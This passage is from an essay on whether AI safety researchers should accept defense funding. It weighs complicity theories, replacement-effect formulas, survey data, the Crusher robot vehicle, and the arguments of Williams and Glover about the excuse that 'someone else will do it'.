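Nobody can measure these factors on a common scale, but the formula shows how they combine. If a researcher couldn't have known how her work would be used, her responsibility is zero and so is her blame. If she knew but didn't share the wrongful purpose, only the second term is zero. Because the first term multiplies badness by contribution, a small contribution to a massacre can be as blameworthy as a large contribution to a minor wrong.

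Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be justified. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. In their view, the agency should admit that it is contributing to wrongdoing, even if refusing would be worse. A safety researcher who expects an army to kill fewer civilians with her help could say the same about her own work.

### Three projects

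The table applies both accounts to three kinds of safety research, assuming an army later uses the results in a deliberate, unlawful attack.

| | Trojan detector built for an intelligence agency | Robustness method later used to recognize targets | Open interpretability tool that everyone adopts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How it helps the attack | Stops others from sabotaging the model | Finds more targets in bad conditions | Helps engineers fix the model |
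| What the researcher could foresee | Government use of the models it checks | Targeting, if the sponsor or data pointed to it | Some military use among many others |
| Did she take part, on Kutz's account? | In getting AI into service, but not clearly in the attack | Only if she worked with the military or its contractor | No |
| Blame, on Lepora and Goodin's account | Slight to moderate | Slight to serious | Very slight |

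A Trojan detector can protect civilians by exposing a trigger that an enemy planted to make a drone attack them. It can also deprive a drone's intended victims of a defense by exposing a trigger they planted to disable it. A researcher in a program such as IARPA's TrojAI knows from the start that an intelligence agency is paying for the detector. Her contribution would be especially important if the agency used only models that a detector had cleared.

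The robustness method is the most troubling case, and the one where the details matter most. If the professor who studies why image models confuse vehicles uses public photographs, and an arms company adapts her method five years later, her contribution is fairly distant and she foresaw such uses only in general terms. If the company gives her drone images and she improves the model's performance on them, she is helping to build a targeting system, even if she never touches the weapon. Similarly, in the online summary, a researcher who improves facial recognition is a contributor to later harm, while consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime are full partners in the wrong.

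The interpretability researcher did not take part in any military project, and hospitals and banks benefit from her tool as much as armies do. An astrophysicist interviewed in Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said that scientists are "curiously complicit" because the military can take whatever it wants from published research. They are complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, but they bear very little blame when their contribution is remote and the military is one user among thousands. The interpretability researcher does have one disadvantage compared with the other two, because nobody can recall a published tool, whereas a researcher who maintains a detector for an agency can stop when a war becomes unjust.

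### The same result with different funding

Refusing defense money doesn't keep a researcher's work out of weapons if she publishes it. If two laboratories publish the same robustness method on the same day, one funded by DARPA and the other by a foundation, an arms company can use either paper in a weapon, so both papers contribute equally to it.

The source of the money can still affect her responsibility. The DARPA team applied to a program that described military uses, so its members can't easily claim they didn't foresee those uses. They also agreed to take part in a military program, which matters most to Kutz. And they have probably helped in ways that don't appear in the paper, such as explaining the method to officials. If the foundation's team does the same, much of the difference disappears.

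The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers refuses military money for another reason. He told Trinity News that "there is virtuous research funded by military agencies", but that accepting the money would not send a clear message. He calls his refusal "a testimony". This reason applies even when the published result would be harmless and the same without military funding. But it works only if other people know about the refusal, so it gives little support to someone who quietly applies elsewhere.

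### Basic and humanitarian research

Many AI professionals would take defense money for some purposes but not others. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, surveyed people with AI skills at American companies for Georgetown's CSET. About 38% felt positive about working on DoD-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative. They were more positive about grants for basic research than for applied research, though only 42 people answered that question.

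In an experiment, each respondent considered one hypothetical DoD contract. When the project was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the American version and 81% on a version with allies. Only 42% were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle.

The survey went to about 4,000 people but got only 160 responses, and the 42% represents eight people out of nineteen. The respondents worked in industry in 2020, so their answers may not reflect what academic safety researchers think now. But the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects is unlikely to be due to chance.

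The survey also suggests that the national defense argument mostly persuades people who already favor DoD work. Among respondents who felt positive about such work, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative.

The distinction between basic and applied research is sound when a result has many possible uses and the researcher can't tell which will matter. But it does no more than ease researchers' discomfort if the sponsor has already described a military use, as the Army Research Office did when it suggested that laser sensing could help aim artillery.

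The humanitarian distinction is stronger, because a researcher who forecasts storms for disaster relief is helping with something good. The distinction holds as long as the project serves that purpose. If the DoD later used the same forecasts to plan air strikes, she would have to reconsider her involvement.

### A combat vehicle without a gun

According to Widder and colleagues, a discussion of military funding at Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science distinguished weapons research from other research, and counted Crusher, a 6.5-ton robot vehicle, as other research because the university had not built a weapon onto it.

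The university's own descriptions make this hard to accept. Its National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) built the vehicle with money from DARPA and the Army, and NREC's brochure *Crusher* calls it an "unmanned ground combat vehicle". On its website, NREC says that such vehicles "enable new war-fighting capabilities". In the university's announcement, Watzman and Spice reported that the center's director expected them to serve first in convoys and support, then in tactical roles. Crusher could carry more than 8,000 pounds of payload and armor.

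The distinction has some merit. Crusher was a test vehicle that nobody intended to mass-produce, and its technology could also have been useful on farms and in mines. A robot convoy can save drivers' lives. Someone who builds a vehicle is usually less directly involved in killing than someone who builds a gun.

But nobody on a project with "combat vehicle" in its name could claim not to know what it might be for. Getting a robot to cross rough ground by itself is also probably harder than attaching a gun to it. The Army later hired NREC to build an updated version, according to AFCEA, a military technology association. A university that makes this distinction could ask whether it would be surprised if the Army added a gun, because if it wouldn't be, the lack of one is a poor excuse.

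Carnegie Mellon has also defended its military research more directly, telling PublicSource that contributing to national security is part of its mission. People can disagree with that defense, but the university is at least open about what the work is for.

### Implicated without being at fault

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, argue that AI researchers are "implicated subjects" even if they have never worked on a weapon. The term, from Michael Rothberg, describes people who contribute to an unjust system, or benefit from it, without controlling it or directly harming anyone. Military money helped build the field of AI, and today's researchers get funding, salaries and status from a system that also produces weapons. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say this is a reason to work to change the system, not a reason for blame or guilt.

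They are right that a researcher can owe something to the people a system harms even if she did nothing wrong. They also recognize that a tenured professor can do more about the harm than a foreign student. But nearly everyone in the field is implicated, so the concept can't help a researcher decide whether the Trojan detector is more acceptable than the targeting method. Someone who deserves blame for a particular weapon could even use it as an excuse by saying that everyone in AI is implicated.

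Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise researchers to refuse military money when they can. They tell those who can't to examine how their work serves military agendas and to look for ways to "sabotage" this through collective action. A strike or a public protest could do that honestly. Secretly weakening a safety tool would be much worse than refusing to build it, because an army that trusted the tool could kill people by accident. A researcher who can't do the work in good conscience should leave the project.

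## What difference does it make if one researcher declines?

Early in 2026, AE Studio posted its invitation to join AICRAFT on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig replied that such work should not be welcome in any AI safety forum. He compared the invitation to an oil company recruiting for greener drilling at an environmental conference. In his view, aligning AI with a military makes it more dangerous, so researchers should aim for AI with firm moral principles instead.

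Mike Vaiana of AE Studio answered that the project was basic research (6.1). He said that even people who shared Rorvig's values had no reason to oppose it unless they wanted to stop all basic research on alignment. Another commenter argued more generally that the DoD will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help. If they refuse, the commenter said, the DoD will have less talent to draw on and its systems will be less well aligned, so the researchers would avoid taking part but make the world more dangerous.

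That argument is about alignment researchers refusing as a group, but each of them decides only for herself. If one declines and an equally good researcher takes her place, the DoD's systems will be as well aligned as if she had accepted. The argument applies to her only if the military harm would happen without her but some of the safety benefit would not. That may be true, depending on who would replace her and what else she could do.

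### A formula for the reply

Let S be the safety benefit of her project and H the military harm it leads to. S′ and H′ are the benefit and harm of the project that another team would do with the money, and r is the chance that a team does so. O is the value of what she would do instead. If she accepts, the result is S − H. If she declines, the result is on average r(S′ − H′) + O. Accepting therefore changes the outcome by:

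(S − H) − r(S′ − H′) − O

Suppose S = 10, H = 4, S′ = 6, H′ = 4 and r = 0.9. Her project is worth 6, but declining it loses only 4.2, because there is a 90% chance that another team would do something worth 2. She does 1.2 more good by accepting if her alternative is worth 3, but 0.8 more by declining if it is worth 5. The units are arbitrary and nobody can measure these values precisely, but the formula shows which estimates matter most.

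| | Before subtracting O | If O = 3 | If O = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 4.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| The other team is just as good (S′ = 10) | 0.6 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Nobody would replace her (r = 0) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Both projects do three times the harm (H = H′ = 12) | 3.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

Tripling the harm makes little difference, because most of it would happen whether or not she declined. If someone would certainly replace her and both projects would do the same harm, H and H′ cancel, leaving S − S′ − O. The result then doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

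The formula leaves out the work the other team would have done without the award. If that work is worth O′, her accepting adds rO′ to the case for taking the money, because it frees the other team to do that work. With two identical teams and certain replacement, the total is zero, as it should be, since the teams have only swapped projects.

### How easily could someone replace her?

DoD research programs usually get more applicants than they can fund, as SDI did even during the boycott. AI Forge probably will too. It accepted only one abstract per university in the first round, so a professor who declined to apply may have made room for a colleague.

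But finding someone else to take the money is easier than finding someone to do the same project. Vaiana said AE Studio was particularly interested in ideas that would probably go untested without AICRAFT. If a researcher with such an idea declined, another applicant would get the engineers, but probably nobody would test her idea. Vaiana also announced AE Studio's new government-funded program, in which the six researchers have to address one of six open questions. When the sponsor sets the questions, as DARPA usually does, a replacement is more likely to do similar research.

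The quality of the replacement is harder to judge. AE Studio believes that alignment specialists are scarce, which would make the next-best applicant considerably worse. But Britain's Alignment Project turned away hundreds of teams in its first round, which suggests that many teams want to do alignment research and lack the money. We can't tell from this how many of them are good, or how many could take American defense money.

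Competition for civilian grants also affects the value of declining. If a researcher turns down DARPA and wins an Alignment Project grant, she probably takes it from another team. The field then gains only the difference between her project and theirs, so O may be smaller than it looks. AICRAFT is unusual because it takes only about four hours of a researcher's time, so she has little reason to decline unless she objects to the work itself or to its sponsor.

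### What happens to the money?

Refusing defense money usually doesn't reduce military funding, as people who refuse it sometimes hope, because the money stays in the defense budget. The program manager can fund the next proposal or possibly another project. If that project is surveillance software, it could do much more harm than the research that was turned down. Money moves from defense to civilian science only if the government moves it, as it did for some computer science programs around the time of the Mansfield Amendment.

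Money is also fungible inside a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million from a foundation and plans to spend $600,000 on robustness research and $400,000 on research on how governments misuse AI. DARPA then offers $600,000 for the robustness work. If the laboratory accepts and moves the foundation's money to the misuse research, its robustness research doesn't change, and DARPA has in effect paid for $600,000 of additional research on government misuse. If the foundation instead cuts its grant by $600,000, the laboratory gains nothing, and DARPA has in effect paid for whatever the foundation supports next.

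Many AI safety groups could make such shifts. For example, the AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit founded by AE Studio, lists the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among its funders and says it engages actively with DARPA. This doesn't show that defense money has freed up any of its other funding. Grants for a specific purpose are harder to move, though the head of a laboratory can still raise less for robustness next year and more for misuse. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether defense grants to AI safety groups drive away other funders, so a laboratory considering one should ask its existing funders what they would do.

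Fungibility is also a problem for a researcher who declines defense money but continues the same project. The DoD can still use whatever she publishes, and it can spend the money it saved on something else. To give the military less help, she would have to change her topic as well as her funder.

### Does the DoD want safe systems enough to wait for them?

The commenter who replied to Rorvig also claimed that the DoD has a better incentive than AI companies to solve alignment, because it can't use systems that pursue hidden goals. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, is much less optimistic. She takes the deep cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office as a sign that the DoD wants to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous testing it has relied on since the 1980s.

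If Khlaaf is right, the commenter is wrong about the DoD's incentives but right that it will use AI anyway. That changes both S and H. Safety research does less harm if it doesn't persuade the DoD to use a system it would otherwise have held back. But an agency in a hurry may also ignore a researcher's warnings, and her project would then do less good. To gauge this, she could ask which decision her results would inform and whether anyone could delay a system because of them.

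Another argument for refusing is that if safety research prevents small accidents, officials and the public may see less reason for caution and allow something worse later. This is plausible, but it's a bad basis for a decision about military AI, because the accidents could kill people and nobody can be confident that officials would learn the right lesson from them.

### George and the weapons laboratory

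Some people object to basing the decision on estimates of its consequences, and better estimates wouldn't satisfy them. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, a chemist who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who doesn't share his objections and will pursue the research more eagerly.

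In the formula, r is 1, there is no safety benefit on either side, and George has no other work to give up. If he would do 4 units of harm and his rival 7, taking the job reduces the harm by 3 units. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, would say he should obviously accept.

Williams doubts that George should obviously take the weapons job, and he objects even more to the utilitarian's reasoning. He thinks each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Utilitarian reasoning treats the harm George would do and the harm his rival would do as the same kind of thing, differing only in amount. But George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams calls this a loss of integrity.

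Most people find this persuasive in some cases. Vaiana told Rorvig that he had once refused to take part in an experiment that put an electrode into a living fly's brain, because he couldn't be sure the fly wasn't suffering. His refusal wasn't silly, even though someone else could presumably have done the experiment. But other considerations can outweigh integrity. Williams also imagined a soldier who will kill twenty captives unless a traveler shoots one of them, and he thought the utilitarian was probably right that the traveler should shoot.

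Unlike George, an AI safety researcher may be able to take military work without going against her convictions. *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas*, a blog post on George's case, considers whether he could take a weapons job if he would be working on detectors or other defenses. It suggests that his principles might even favor this, but sets the question aside because Williams clearly meant offensive weapons. For safety researchers, that question is often the main one. Someone who opposes unreliable military AI, for example, can work on making it reliable. A pacifist on the same project would be much closer to George's position.

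### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover is more willing to judge actions by their results, but he thinks people who use this excuse often overlook some of them. His 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), discusses a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that his country shouldn't do this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't.

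Glover replies that the scientist's other options matter. A person who cares about doing good could look for more useful research, whereas the rival candidate probably doesn't choose his work that way, so O in the formula is likely to be greater than O′. If the scientist accepts, colleagues who respect him may also think better of weapons research. Refusing on principle makes it slightly less respectable and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

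Williams doubted that effects like these could decide George's case, because George's position isn't public enough for many people to notice what he does. Glover concedes that they sometimes aren't enough, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has little chance of other work. People are more likely to notice what a well-known alignment researcher does, because the field is small and its members argue about such choices in public. A doctoral student who quietly turns down a place on a DARPA project will probably influence nobody.

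Glover is also less impressed than Williams by appeals to integrity. Someone who feels revulsion at animal experiments may decide that her reaction was excessive after considering what medicine gains from them, and she doesn't lose her identity by changing her mind. He illustrates the danger of caring too much about one's own virtue with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling a wicked woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. A researcher makes a similar mistake if she refuses military funding only to keep her own record clean, while believing that her refusal will harm others.

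### When many researchers refuse

A group can do serious harm, or prevent it, even if no single member seems to make a difference. Kagan (2011) describes this as a problem for anyone who judges actions by their results, because each member can truthfully say the outcome would have been the same without her.

Glover distinguishes two versions of the problem. In an election, one more vote changes nothing unless it makes or breaks a tie. In other cases, harm builds up gradually. He imagines 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits who each steal one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

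Refusing defense money can reduce both the number of research projects and their quality. Suppose DARPA has ten equal awards to make and 40 qualified teams. The first 30 refusals don't reduce the number of projects, because ten willing teams remain. Every refusal after that leaves one more award unfilled. But if the best teams refuse early, the quality of the research falls gradually from the start.

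This is a serious problem for a partial boycott. The loss of safety research that the LessWrong commenter warned about starts with the first few refusals, but the reduction in military research that the boycotters want doesn't start until the thirty-first. Until then, DARPA still funds ten projects, and the people doing them may care less about safety. If a researcher expects five others to refuse, she can't justify joining them by saying it will slow the program.

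A researcher might have a better justification for declining if refusals spread. Glover uses "spirals" for effects that feed on themselves, such as a run on a currency, in which each sale makes other people more likely to sell. Early refusals could likewise make later ones easier and discourage students from entering the field. But Glover admits that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. The SDI pledge spread quickly across physics departments, yet the program still had plenty of applicants.

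Researchers could avoid some of the harm of a failed boycott by making their pledges conditional. In the example, each team could pledge to refuse only if at least 34 others sign. With 35 refusals, DARPA could fill only five of its ten awards. If too few teams signed, none would have given up funding or left the work to less careful people. A conditional pledge wouldn't help someone like George much, because his objection doesn't depend on what others do. The signers would also need to believe that fewer projects are better than ten good ones, which the LessWrong commenter would deny.

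### An argument that could excuse almost anything

Glover points out that there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. If replacement were a good enough excuse, almost any job would be acceptable. The formula also permits too much. Suppose the benefits in the first example stay the same, but both projects do 100 units of harm and the chance of replacement is 99%. If O = 3, accepting still scores 0.06 higher than declining, even though the project does ten times as much harm as good.

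Glover thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" fails to answer the argument that someone else would take the job, because the description of the act has to include its circumstances. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But the scientist's real question is what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and in that case nothing would change. Glover also doubts that a list of forbidden jobs would work unless somebody could explain what belongs on it.

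People also have a motive to overestimate r, since believing that one's salary makes no difference to anybody is convenient. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of Glover's paper, describes the worry that if the argument were widely accepted, people would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behavior.

A researcher can guard against this by first asking whether the project would be worth doing if nobody could replace her (r = 0). In the first example it would be, because S − H is 6, and she needs the chance of replacement only to compare the project with her other options. With three times the harm, S − H is −2, and her case for accepting depends entirely on someone else being willing to do the same harm. She should then have much better evidence about that person than a low success rate, and even then she would be in George's position.
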